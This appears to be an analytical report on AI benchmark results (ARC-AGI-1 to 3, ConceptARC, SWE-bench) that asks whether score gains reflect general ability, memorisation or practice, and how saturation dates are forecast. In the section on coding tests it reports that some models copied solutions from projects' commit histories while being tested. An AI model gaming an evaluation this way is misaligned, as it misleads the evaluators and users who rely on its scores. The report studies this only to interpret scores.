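The gains on ARC-AGI seem to carry over only partly to unfamiliar tasks. Claude Opus 5 improved much less on a private set of puzzle games than on ARC-AGI-3. Earlier models often solved grid puzzles with rules the designers had not intended, and GPT-5.2 lost points when researchers merely replaced the digits in the grids with punctuation marks. However, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer moves than the typical person on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels and did very well on research mathematics.

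### What each explanation predicts

A score can rise quickly because the model has become more capable in general, or because its developer has fitted it to the test. Fitting can mean that the model has memorised the benchmark's own tasks or that it has practised on similar ones. These causes predict different results on other tests:

| Cause of the rise | New tasks of the same kind | Next version of the test | Unrelated tests |
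|---|---|---|---|
| Memorised tasks | Score collapses | Score collapses | No gain |
| Practice on similar tasks | Score holds | Score falls further than the added difficulty explains | Little or no gain |
| Greater general ability | Score holds | Score falls only as far as the added difficulty explains | Scores rise too |

New tasks of the same kind can show whether a model memorised earlier tasks, but not whether it practised on similar ones. The next version of a test reveals more, but only if someone can say how much harder it is. The causes of higher scores can also occur together, and practice on a wide enough range of games might itself make a model more capable in general.

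### New games

Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, up from 1.5% for Opus 4.8. The Decoder reports that its improvement over its predecessor was far smaller on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzle games, which Anthropic could not have studied in advance. Opus 5 scored 43.4 on Witness, statistically tied with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and with Claude Fable 5, although Anthropic's Fable-class models had scored only about 20% on ARC-AGI-3.

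Results on two games suggest a reason. Opus 5 stated the hidden rules of a Witness puzzle built from common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. One would expect this from a model trained on many ordinary puzzle games.

Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize objected that neither game proves much. A puzzle with common mechanics may not test novelty, and a poor result on one unusual game may be an isolated case. Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games, although its total score was far lower. Ning later clarified that Opus 5 had made broader gains on Witness, but that they were much smaller than its gains on ARC-AGI-3.

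Comparing the size of the two gains is also hard because the same growth in ability raises scores on some tests more than on others. On a test with a curve half as steep as ARC-AGI-3's, the growth that took Anthropic's score from 1.5% to 30.2% would take a model from about 12% to 43%. That is less than a fourfold increase, with no targeted training involved. Witness is therefore moderate evidence that some of Opus 5's gain was specific to ARC-AGI-3. Detailed results from many unusual games would make that evidence stronger.

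A much larger gap appeared when people wrote a strategy for the model. In tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known ARC-AGI-3 game with a hand-built harness, but 0% on an unfamiliar game, according to The Decoder. The first result shows that the model could read the grid and send valid moves. It lacked a strategy for the second game, and the one in its harness was useless there. The experiment covers only two games, and it involves a harness fitted to a game, not a model trained on one. Still, it shows that a nearly perfect score on one game can fail to predict performance on the next.

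Astra scored 99.9% on hidden games with the Provider Adapter harness, which has memory features but no strategies for particular games. ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness that lets a model write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program for navigation, then added one for combat and one that modelled the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Astra made these tools itself, though they were as specific to the game as a hand-built strategy.

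In Epoch AI's *Mystery Game Puzzles*, models must find the single best move in each of 100 positions from a variant of a well-known game, which Epoch AI keeps secret to discourage preparation. The benchmark closely resembles Epoch AI's Chess Puzzles. A model may do worse on the secret game because people have written less about it than about chess, so comparing one model's scores on the two benchmarks doesn't reveal much. But if a new model scores 30 points higher than an older one on chess and only five points higher on the secret game, practice on chess becomes a likely explanation.

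### Whether models find the intended rules

A model can also solve a puzzle with a rule that works only by coincidence. Melanie Mitchell's group at the Santa Fe Institute has studied this with ConceptARC, a set of simple grid puzzles each focused on one idea, such as inside and outside. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 on 480 of these puzzles, asking for the rule as well as the output grid.

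With the grids written as numbers, o3 solved 68% to 77% of the puzzles, depending on the settings, while people solved 73%. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or wrong rule, compared with about 7% for people. In one puzzle, the solver had to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed sorting the objects by size, breaking ties by the number that stood for their colour, and removing the first two. This rule fitted all the examples but failed on the test grid because the colour numbers are arbitrary.

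The gap between o3 and people may be smaller than these figures suggest. Beger and colleagues could not classify about 19% of the rules people gave with correct grids. If all of those were unintended or wrong, the human figure would be about 26%. That seems unlikely, but because of the unclassified rules, the study gives a range for people rather than a single value.

Given the same puzzles as images, o3 solved only 5.6% without programming tools and 29.2% with them. But with tools it described the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles, so its score understated what it had grasped. Accuracy alone can therefore overstate or understate how well a model grasps the rules.

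Beger and colleagues also ran a small experiment on ARC-AGI itself. They replaced each digit in the public evaluation puzzles with a symbol, for example 0 with an exclamation mark, and left everything else unchanged. GPT-5.2's average over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2. Beger and colleagues conclude that training on ARC tasks has fitted the model to the usual digits. But strings of punctuation may be harder for a language model to read, whatever it has trained on. Either way, the model kept most of its ability on ARC-AGI-1, solving about four fifths as many puzzles as before.

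#### Using the same rule in several ways

*PotARCin*, another study from Mitchell's group, tests whether a model can use a task's rule in five ways: writing it as a program, telling valid examples from invalid ones, inventing an example, repairing a faulty one, and working back from an output grid to a possible input. Five leading models of early 2026 produced the correct output grid for 63% to 89% of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, but passed all five tests on only 21% to 58%. They passed all five on 1% to 8% of 50 new handmade tasks.

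Part of this drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests. A model that passes each of five independent tests 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time. Nobody gave the five tests to a comparable group of people, and most of the models ran with low reasoning effort, so 8% isn't evidence that the models are far below human level.

The contradictions are more informative. Sometimes a model wrote a correct program for a rule but gave a wrong answer in another test of the same rule. On the public tasks, only 21% of those wrong answers agreed with the model's own program. The model had found the rule once and failed to apply it elsewhere. But ordinary unreliability could produce the same result, because each test started a fresh conversation and the model had to work out the rule again. In a comparison on 20 tasks, GPT-5.4 failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when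 asked five different questions, and in 20.2% when asked the same kind of question five times. Most of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from unreliability, and a smaller part from changing the question.

#### Sixteen hundred new puzzles

*ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026) tested freely available models on 1,600 new puzzles built around the same ideas as ConceptARC. A program generated the puzzles, and people checked them all. Eight reasoning models averaged 54% on the original puzzles and 31% on the new ones. The models may have trained on the originals, which have been public since 2023, but the new puzzles may also be harder. In the new counting puzzles, for instance, the answer appears as coloured stripes over the input grid, whereas the originals typically used separate bars.

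Each new puzzle has ten test grids, which show how reliably a model applies a rule. The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, solved at least one grid for 93% of puzzles but all ten for only 23%. Its average accuracy was 63%, and a model that solved each grid independently at that rate would get all ten right about 1% of the time. So Qwen had a rule that worked consistently on many puzzles and one that worked only sometimes on many others.

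Mondorf and colleagues also compared the models' internal activity on different puzzles. In Qwen's middle layers, activity on one puzzle was closer to activity on a puzzle requiring the same operation, such as recolouring, than to activity on a puzzle requiring a different operation in 73% of comparisons. If the model treats every puzzle as a separate problem, this figure should be about 50%, the rate expected by chance. It fell only to 72% when the comparison was restricted to puzzles that looked alike. Qwen therefore seems to represent operations in a way that carries over between puzzles, although Mondorf and colleagues have not shown that it uses those representations to find its answers.

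VARC, a network with 18 million parameters, is much smaller than the language models and was trained only on examples of the 1,600 puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it solved 18% of the test grids. With 24, it solved 77%, more than any of the language models. The gain came from training on more examples of the same rules, so a score can rise by almost 60 points without a more general system.

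### What a harder version can show

OpenAI's o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1 and 3% on ARC-AGI-2. OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had not trained this version of o3 on ARC data. If that is correct, direct practice on the first test does not explain the drop, even though one would expect a similar drop from a model fitted to that test.

The choice of new tasks explains more of the drop in scores. ARC Prize designed the second version to be hard for reasoning models in particular, so their scores had to fall whatever the source of their earlier success. People show no comparable drop. Beger and colleagues cite an average human score of 64% on the public evaluation tasks of ARC-AGI-1, and test-takers solved 66% of the pairs they attempted on ARC-AGI-2. The two groups worked under different conditions, but the figures suggest that the second version is harder mainly for AI. The drop therefore shows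 that o3 lacked some abilities that people have, but its score on the first test may still have reflected real ability.

The curves for the two versions of ARC-AGI reach 50% about ten points apart on the Epoch Capabilities Index, or a little over eight months at the usual pace of progress. This gap is large enough for a model to score more than 50% on one version and 3% on the other, but small enough that later models closed it within a year.

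Two models' scores on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 did not predict which would do better at the games of ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize, and GPT-5.6 scored 92.5%. On ARC-AGI-3, Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much as GPT-5.6.

Even this comparison depends on the test setup, since OpenAI nearly tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games by changing two settings. On one game, no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness, but Sol completed all six levels with OpenAI's. A low score on a new version can mean that the old gains don't transfer, that the organisers chose tasks on which models fail, or that the harness lacks something the model normally relies on. ConceptARC-100, the set of 1,600 generated puzzles, avoids the second problem because its makers did not choose puzzles based on whether models fail them.

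### Memorised and faulty coding tasks

SWE-bench is more exposed to memorisation than ARC-AGI because its tasks come from public software projects. Models may have read both the bug reports and the fixes during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported evidence of this in every model it examined. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks for up to 15 turns each, and all three reproduced some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some bug reports. Given only a task's ID, Gemini gave details of the report and the fix, including line numbers.

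Such recall doesn't show how many points memorisation added. GPT-5.2's solutions to 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible give a better indication. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the bug report never mentioned, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that introduced it. Without those 31 solutions, GPT-5.2's score would have been about six points lower. Some may have come from lucky guesses or general knowledge of the software, but six points is a reasonable estimate of what prior exposure could have contributed on these tasks. Prior exposure may have helped on ordinary tasks too.

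Faulty tests, by contrast, lower scores. At least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs, and OpenAI judged 59.4% of those tasks seriously flawed, or about 82 tasks and 16% of the benchmark. Many tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for features that the task description didn't request. A model that solved every sound task and no flawed one would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time. Epoch AI now labels *SWE-bench Verified* "Flawed".

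OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a set of longer tasks, as a replacement. OpenAI's checks found fewer and milder signs of memorisation on it, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. The best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. But in July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. AI agents supervised by humans had found 200 broken tasks, and engineers had found 249 in a separate review, so OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the test was faulty.

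OpenAI's estimate of the share of broken tasks is hard to reconcile with the top score of 80.3%. Some broken tasks are too easy because their tests let incomplete fixes pass, but these make up only 4% to 9% of the benchmark. Even if models passed all of those, the other broken tasks would limit scores to roughly 75% to 77%. So either some models passed tests whose requirements they could not have worked out from the instructions alone, or OpenAI counted some difficult but solvable tasks as broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit of the whole set, puts the unsolvable share at 15% to 24%. The top score is consistent with that estimate only if the true share is below about 20%.

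Some models also found the answers during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. A rise of 57 points can therefore come from better programming or from copied solutions. The answers to ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles aren't public, so practice on similar tasks is a more likely explanation for gains there than memorisation.

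### How Opus 5 and Astra played

ARC Prize attributes Opus 5's lead on ARC-AGI-3 to stronger logical reasoning, which made the model better at exploring and planning in unfamiliar games. According to The Decoder's report on the analysis, Opus 5 translated games into algebraic notation and worked out equations for reflections, which the testers had not seen a model do before. It finished four of its five newly solved games at or above human level. A few months earlier, models often recognised what a single move did but missed the rule behind it.

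Astra's notes were even more compact. In one game, it recorded a plan to extend one coloured mechanism to length 3, retract a second to 2, then shorten the first to 1. Other notes linked each operation to the coordinates of the control that performed it. A model that had only memorised successful sequences of moves would have no use for such notes, since they describe how the game works. But ARC Prize's analysis can't show where the skill came from. A model trained on thousands of similar games might also have learned to take notes like these.

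ARC Prize measured how many moves people used by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it had not selected for skill at puzzles. With the Provider Adapter harness at maximum effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels. The baseline is harder to beat because it leaves out everyone who failed. It is also easier to beat in one respect, because participants earned a $5 bonus for each completed game, which gave them no reason to save moves.

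The result also doesn't separate learning within a game from earlier experience. A player who has seen similar mechanics explores less and so needs fewer moves. Opus 5 stated the rules of one Witness puzzle before touching it, which is as efficient as play can be but involves no learning from that puzzle. People also bring experience of other games to ARC-AGI-3, but nobody knows how much more Astra had.

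ARC Prize calls Astra a step change in the abilities of leading models and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but adds that "we are not claiming that it is AGI." The games test only a narrow range of skills. Each has a fixed goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect, whereas real problems are often open-ended and unpredictable. ARC Prize had said at the benchmark's launch that a top score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra's success.

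### Scores on unrelated tests

Practice on puzzle games can hardly explain all of Astra's gains, since it also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath. But a large company can prepare a model for mathematics and games separately, so gains on both don't prove a common cause. The evidence that Opus 5 improved outside puzzle games is weaker, because its overall index value is almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's.

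One informal test suggests otherwise. The blogger derekjames, in *[SOLVED!] My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5*, reports that Opus 5 was the first model to complete his own text adventure. Fable 5 had worked out the game's rotating room in two of three trials but never finished the game. However, he had adjusted the harness before Opus 5 succeeded, which may account for some of the improvement, and the test covers only one game.

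Krakauer looked for a common cause in the scores of 39 models on 14 tests. If one general ability drives progress, a model that does well on one test should do well on the others. Across eight tests, scores were positively correlated for all 28 pairs of tests, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect. For 19 models with complete scores on five tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation. In human intelligence testing, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60%.

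Krakauer acknowledges that these numbers make the case for general ability look stronger than it is. Newer models do better than older ones on nearly everything, so any two tests will appear related when the sample spans several years, just as children's shoe sizes and vocabularies grow together without one causing the other. Models from different companies also learn from much of the same text, and companies work to raise scores on the same well-known tests.

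Comparing models from a shorter period reduces the effect of time. One factor explained 92% of the variation in scores on four tests among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when reasoning models arrived. Krakauer suggests that models have become more specialised. That would fit with developers' use of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers during this period. It would also make a high ARC-AGI score less informative about other abilities. But with four models, one factor must explain at least a third of the variation even if the scores are random, so the decline may be due to chance.

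## How saturation dates are forecast and how the forecasts have fared

Forecasts of benchmark scores have been both too low and too high. In 2021, forecasters expected the best score on MATH to be 12.7% a year later, but a model reached 50.3%. A 2025 forecast put SWE-bench Verified at 87% by January 2026, about six points too high. On ARC-AGI-3, extending the trend up to July 2026 suggested that a frontier model would reach 90% at the end of December, but GPT-6 Astra passed that mark on 2 September with a harness that preserved its reasoning. A first score of 5% can be a useful warning that scores are about to climb, but it is a poor guide to when they will reach 90%.

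### Fitting a curve to past scores

The simplest method uses only the benchmark's frontier scores. The forecaster converts them to log-odds, draws a straight line through them and finds the date when the line reaches 2.20, the log-odds of 90%. This amounts to fitting a logistic S-curve with a ceiling of 100%.

The Gompertz curve is another S-shape, but it approaches its ceiling more slowly:

$$P(t) = L\,e^{-b e^{-ct}}$$

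Here $L$ is the ceiling, and $b$ and $c$ determine when the score rises and how fast. A Gompertz curve is steepest at 37% of its ceiling, and a logistic curve at 50%.

Krakauer fitted both curves and a straight line to the record scores on five benchmarks. He compared the fits using the Akaike information criterion (AIC), where a lower value is better. A closer fit lowers the AIC, and each adjustable number in the formula raises it.

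| Benchmark | Record scores | Logistic | Gompertz | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 7 | 25.9 | 26.1 | 27.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 10 | 44.3 | 45.0 | 43.5 |
| MATH | 9 | 43.5 | 44.8 | 36.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10 | 35.8 | 34.7 | 37.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | 8 | 16.7 | 16.8 | 29.6 |

Statisticians usually treat a difference of less than about 2 as too small to show which model is better. By that standard, the straight line is clearly better on MATH and clearly worse on GPQA Diamond, and the other three results are close. The two S-curves never differ by more than 1.3, so these data can't show which describes benchmark scores better.

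Even the close results favour the S-curves too much, because there are so few scores and each S-curve has four adjustable numbers while the line has two. The standard correction for small samples would add 20 to the logistic curve's value on MMLU and only 3 to the line's, so the line would be chosen instead. On GPQA Diamond, the logistic curve would stay ahead, but by about 2 instead of 13.

The choice of curve sometimes makes little difference to a forecast. The best ARC-AGI-1 score rose from 20% in 2020 to about 34% in early 2024. Both a straight line through those scores and a line through their log-odds reach 90% in the late 2030s. These forecasts are more than ten years too late because the scores gave no sign that reasoning models were coming.

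### A worked example on ARC-AGI-3

On ARC-AGI-3, by contrast, the forecast saturation date depends heavily on the choice of curve. The scores in this example are ARC Prize's, but the dates come from simple arithmetic, not published forecasts.

The first frontier score, 0.50% on 25 March 2026, has log-odds of −5.29. By 9 July, GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% had raised the log-odds to −2.47, a gain of 2.82 in 106 days. Reaching 90% required another 4.67, which would take 175 days at the same pace, until 31 December. The table repeats the calculation for each new record, with the pace always measured from the March score to that record.

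| Latest record | Score | Log-odds | 90% on a logistic curve | 90% on a Gompertz curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March 2026 | 0.50% | −5.29 | No date | No date |
| About 1 June 2026 | 1.5% | −4.18 | June 2027 | May 2029 |
| 9 July 2026 | 7.8% | −2.47 | 31 December 2026 | October 2027 |
| 24 July 2026 | 30.2% | −0.84 | 15 October 2026 | February 2027 |
| 2 September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.52 | 19 October 2026 | December 2026 |

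Scores up to April were not enough to forecast a saturation date, because one score doesn't define a trend and GPT-5.5's 0.43% that spring was no improvement. In July, the two curves passed through the same two scores, but their dates for reaching 90% were more than nine months apart.

The logistic forecast made on 9 July underestimated progress from the start. It implied 11% for 24 July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and 27% for 2 September, when Astra scored 62.7%. The forecast made on 24 July was much closer, implying 65% for 2 September, less than three points above Astra's score on the Standard harness.

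Astra scored 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness on the same day. By that result, one July forecast was four months late and the other was six weeks late. The date when scores reached 90% on the Standard harness is uncertain because ARC Prize didn't name a harness for its later scores. If GPT-6.1 Sol's score of 96.4% on 29 September came from the Standard harness, the last two logistic forecasts were two to three weeks late and the last Gompertz forecast was about ten weeks late.

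### Predicting from general ability or training compute

Forecasters can also predict benchmark scores from models' general capability, which helps when a benchmark has few scores of its own. Early work relied on the amount of computing used to train a model. Owen (2024) fitted S-shaped curves relating benchmark scores to the logarithm of training compute, combining models from different developers. *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023) used machine learning instead of a fixed formula to predict scores on BIG-bench, a large collection of language tasks, from a model's size and other details of each experiment.

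Training compute is an imperfect measure because some developers get more out of the same amount. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, therefore put a measure of general ability between compute and the score. In simplified form, with a single ability $S$:

$$\ln\frac{P}{1-P} \approx \beta S + \alpha, \qquad S \approx \theta_f \ln C + \nu_f$$

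$C$ is the training compute, and $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ describe how efficiently a family of models converts compute into ability. The numbers $\beta$ and $\alpha$ depend on the benchmark and are the same for all families.

To estimate ability, Ruan and his co-authors collected the scores of 77 models from 21 families on standard tests. A single weighted average of those scores explained nearly 80% of the variation between models, and three such averages explained about 97%. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would perform on tests that require a model to act over several steps. But they already had GPT-4's scores on the standard tests. Forecasting a saturation date also requires predicting when a model of a given ability will appear.

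Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods, three based on a model's release date and three on its training compute. Some predicted the frontier score directly. Others first predicted a measure of general ability, either a weighted average of benchmark scores or a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. The researchers fitted each method's curves to older models and then predicted the frontier scores of newer ones on six benchmarks.

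| Starting point | No ability measure | Chatbot Arena rating | Average of benchmark scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

The figures are typical errors in percentage points. Combining release date with an average of benchmark scores gave the smallest errors, but the test included only 38 models, few of which set a record.

An error of about nine points in a forecast score can correspond to very different errors in the date. At the pace estimated for ARC-AGI-2, scores rise by nine points in about three weeks near the middle of the scale. Going from 81% to 90% takes a month and a half, and going from 1% to 10% takes almost five months. A method can therefore have small errors in points and still give inaccurate dates for a benchmark where models score close to zero.

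#### What these methods would have predicted for ARC-AGI

Training compute predicts ARC-AGI scores poorly. Language models grew more than 10,000-fold between 2020 and 2024, but their scores on the puzzles barely improved. Pimpale and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for large pre-training runs doubles about every nine months. At that rate, pre-training compute grew less than threefold while the frontier score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 5% to 90%. The estimate leaves out reinforcement learning and test-time compute, which probably raised these scores more than pre-training did, and companies no longer publish the training compute of most leading models.

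Forecasts based on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have been more accurate, though still too late. In June 2025, the best ARC-AGI-2 score was 8.6%. Nobody yet knew how steeply scores on the new test would rise with ability, so a forecaster might have assumed the same steepness as on ARC-AGI-1. If the index rose 14 points a year, scores would then reach 90% around the beginning of 2027, which is half a year too late. For ARC-AGI-3, the steepness implied by the scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol gives a date at the end of March 2027. A forecast from the scores alone was closer because it reflected how much faster models had improved at these games than in general.

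### Base rates from earlier benchmarks

A base-rate forecast ignores the details of a benchmark and assumes it will behave like earlier ones. On 9 July 2026, when the verified frontier score on ARC-AGI-3 first passed 5%, the most comparable tests were the hard ones published in 2025. ARC-AGI-2 had just saturated after about 13 months, FrontierMath Tier 4 was at 88% after about 11, and Humanity's Last Exam had not saturated after 18. ARC-AGI-2, the middle case, implied that ARC-AGI-3 would saturate in August 2027. Including the older tests, ARC-AGI-1, MATH and SWE-bench, moved the forecast to 2028.

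These dates were even later than the others. A handful of tests is a weak basis for a forecast, and crossings seem to have shortened over time, which a simple average does not reflect.

Base rates may be more useful for judging whether a long flat stretch will end. Of the 619 curves with a long flat stretch in Ott and colleagues' collection, 39% ended in a sharp rise. This figure is a rough guide at best, because some of the curves that levelled off had reached their ceiling and others may have risen after the data end in 2022. Still, a forecaster who treated a flat curve as proof of a lasting obstacle would often have been wrong.

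Other researchers look for signs that a benchmark will soon stop distinguishing the leading models. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compares pairs of benchmarks. The five best models on SWE-bench were within 1.3 points of each other on that test but 9.1 points apart on GPQA. The paper combines a model's two scores into a measure of whether the model is stronger at coding or at reasoning than the general trend suggests, and whether the pair of tests is becoming less able to distinguish models. Anyone can calculate this measure from public results. It doesn't give a saturation date, but it also doesn't depend on a threshold such as 90%, which models may never reach on a benchmark with faulty tasks.

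### How human forecasts have turned out

Human forecasters can consider things that a curve leaves out, such as a new training method or a forthcoming model, but they have still underestimated several rapid rises. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from the forecasting company Hypermind for four benchmarks, including MATH, on which the best score was then 6.9%. Forecasters expected a score of 12.7% by June 2022 and about 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly high. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022, about three years earlier than forecast. By April 2025, o3 had reached 99.2%.

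The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs panels of experts and experienced forecasters, got a similar result for LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of very hard programming-contest problems. The median expert forecast for 2026 was 14%, but models reached 33%. The error in time may still be small, because going from 14% to 33% takes about two months at the estimated pace of ARC-AGI-2 and about five months at that of Humanity's Last Exam.

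#### Forecasts that proved too fast

In early 2025, Pimpale and colleagues forecast that the best systems would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by January 2026 (85% in one passage of their paper). The best score that month was about 81%. They had warned that the forecast might be too low because it ignored recent progress from letting models reason for longer.

"Humanity's Last Exam" said that models could plausibly exceed 50% on its benchmark by the end of 2025. The best score in February 2026 was 48.4%, so the forecast was at least a few months early, although it was cautiously worded.

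Forecasters also overestimated progress on one of Steinhardt's four benchmarks, which tested whether image-recognition systems still work on images altered to mislead them. The largest underestimates among these forecasts were in mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers and developers can make large amounts of practice material. The overestimates include a test with faulty tasks and one with questions from more than 100 subjects. This pattern fits the explanations for slow and fast rises in scores, but half a dozen forecasts are too few to confirm it.

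#### Forecasts about ARC-AGI

When Chollet announced o3-preview's results in December 2024, he said early data suggested that o3 might score under 30% on ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of compute, while a smart person would score over 95%. The released o3, which differed from the model he had tested, scored 3.0%, as he had predicted. Human test-takers solved only 66% of the pairs they attempted. They were members of the public, so this doesn't directly contradict his figure for a smart person, but the gap between people and AI was narrower than he suggested.

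In June 2025, ARC Prize described the results of reasoning models as "common and complete failure on ARC-AGI-2" and said it was very confident that AGI still required new ideas. This was a judgement about the models of the time, not a forecast, but a reader would hardly have expected the frontier score to reach 54% that December and 92.5% thirteen months later. The best score in June was already 8.6%, above the level that Chollet and colleagues regard as noise. ARC Prize may still have been right about new ideas, since the 54% score came from a refinement loop around a stronger model.

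ARC Prize predicted that AI systems would keep needing more moves than people on the third version of ARC-AGI. That is still true of brute-force methods but proved wrong for the leading models. Because the score measures how many moves a system needs compared with people, the prediction implied that scores would level off well below 100%.

In July 2026, Alberto wrote that extrapolating from GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% would put the saturation of ARC-AGI-3 by the end of the year. He was half joking about something "the AI guys like to do", but his forecast matches the logistic curve's date of 31 December and was closer to the outcome than the base rates or the Epoch index. He added that reaching 50% now depended less on a more intelligent model than on better software around it. Within three weeks, OpenAI reported 38.3% on the public games for the same model after changing two settings, so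 he was at least partly right on this point.

### Where the errors come from

#### Too few scores and an unknown ceiling

When only a few scores are available, the forecast date can depend heavily on which ones are used. In the July forecast for ARC-AGI-3, changing the first score from 0.50% to 0.37%, the best result in the launch version of the paper, moves the date only from 31 December to 14 December. Starting instead from Opus 4.8's 1.5% in June moves it to about 20 October. A curve through only the scores of 9 and 24 July gives 21 August, which was too early for the Standard harness. The scores alone don't show which starting point is best.

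Forecasters also can't estimate the ceiling from early scores. If ARC-AGI-3 had faulty games that limited scores to 92%, the curve through the March and July scores would reach 90% at the end of February 2027, eight weeks later than with a ceiling of 100%. The two curves would be nearly identical until the autumn.

The assumed ceiling probably explains much of the error in the SWE-bench Verified forecast. Pimpale and colleagues assumed that models could reach 100%. OpenAI later found flawed tests that would limit a model that solved only the sound tasks to about 84%, below the forecast of 87%. For RE-Bench, a test of research engineering, Pimpale and colleagues used its designers' estimate of the highest achievable score. A similar estimate for SWE-bench Verified would have required the kind of audit that OpenAI published a year later.

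ARC Prize tested its puzzles on people, which makes their ceilings easier to estimate. It reports that at least one of the two people who tried the original private ARC-AGI-1 tasks solved each one, and that at least two testers from the general public solved each ARC-AGI-2 task. A forecaster could therefore expect the ceilings to be close to 100%.

#### Model releases and delayed tests

The frontier score changes only when someone tests a better model, so it can stay flat for weeks and then jump, whereas a fitted curve rises a little every day. From 9 to 24 July, the log-odds on ARC-AGI-3 rose by 1.63, which would have taken two months at the average pace since March. A forecast of 31 December therefore means the first suitable release around that date, and companies can bring a release forward or delay it for reasons unrelated to the benchmark.

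Testing can also lag behind a release. Claude Fable 5 came out on 9 June, but ARC Prize only later put Anthropic's Fable-class models at around 20% on ARC-AGI-3. If it had published that score on the release date, a logistic curve from March would have reached 90% on 18 August. Without that score, the forecast in early June was June 2027, ten months later, based on Opus 4.8's 1.5%.

#### Changes in the test setup

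A forecast of a benchmark score depends on how the model will be tested. Pimpale and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with simple software and 62.2% with the best public system. They therefore made separate forecasts for January 2026 of 54% with simple software and 87% with the best available. Their two forecasts for Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, were only 11 points apart, probably because fewer people had tried to raise scores on it.

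The forecasts for ARC-AGI-3 had no such separation, because ARC Prize used a single official harness until September. OpenAI's two settings raised Sol's log-odds on the public games by 1.40, equal to more than seven weeks of progress at the pace from March to July. OpenAI says it looked into the harness because it was puzzled that a model able to solve long-standing mathematical problems did so poorly on simple games. A forecaster could have noticed the same mismatch and allowed for a sudden gain from a better setup.

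#### Developers react to the benchmark

Benchmark scores influence how developers spend their time. Krakauer points out that AI companies work to raise scores on known tests, a feedback loop that human intelligence testing lacks. A saturation date extrapolated from past scores will be too late if companies start working on a test they had ignored, and too early if they lose interest in it or switch to a successor.

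On ARC-AGI-3, a low score helped change the conditions under which later models were tested. OpenAI published its alternative results 20 days after Sol's official score of 7.8%, and by September ARC Prize had agreed to report scores obtained with companies' own memory features. Astra scored 99.9% under the new conditions. Companies may also have trained their models on similar games after the launch, although none has confirmed it. A curve fitted to the spring scores could not have accounted for either reaction.

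### How much notice a first score of 5% gives

On ARC-AGI-1, the score of 20% in 2020 came four and a half to six years before the first score of 90%. On ARC-AGI-2, the score of 8.6% in June 2025 came about 13 months before saturation. That was enough time to prepare, though ARC Prize was describing the results as a failure at the time.

There was much less warning before saturation on ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% eight weeks before Astra scored 99.9%, but the two used different harnesses. The first published score under conditions that preserved the model's reasoning was OpenAI's 38.3% on the public games on 29 July, only five weeks before Astra's result. No score near 5% was published under those conditions, so the warning had to come from a different harness. On the Standard harness, there was at least eight weeks' warning.

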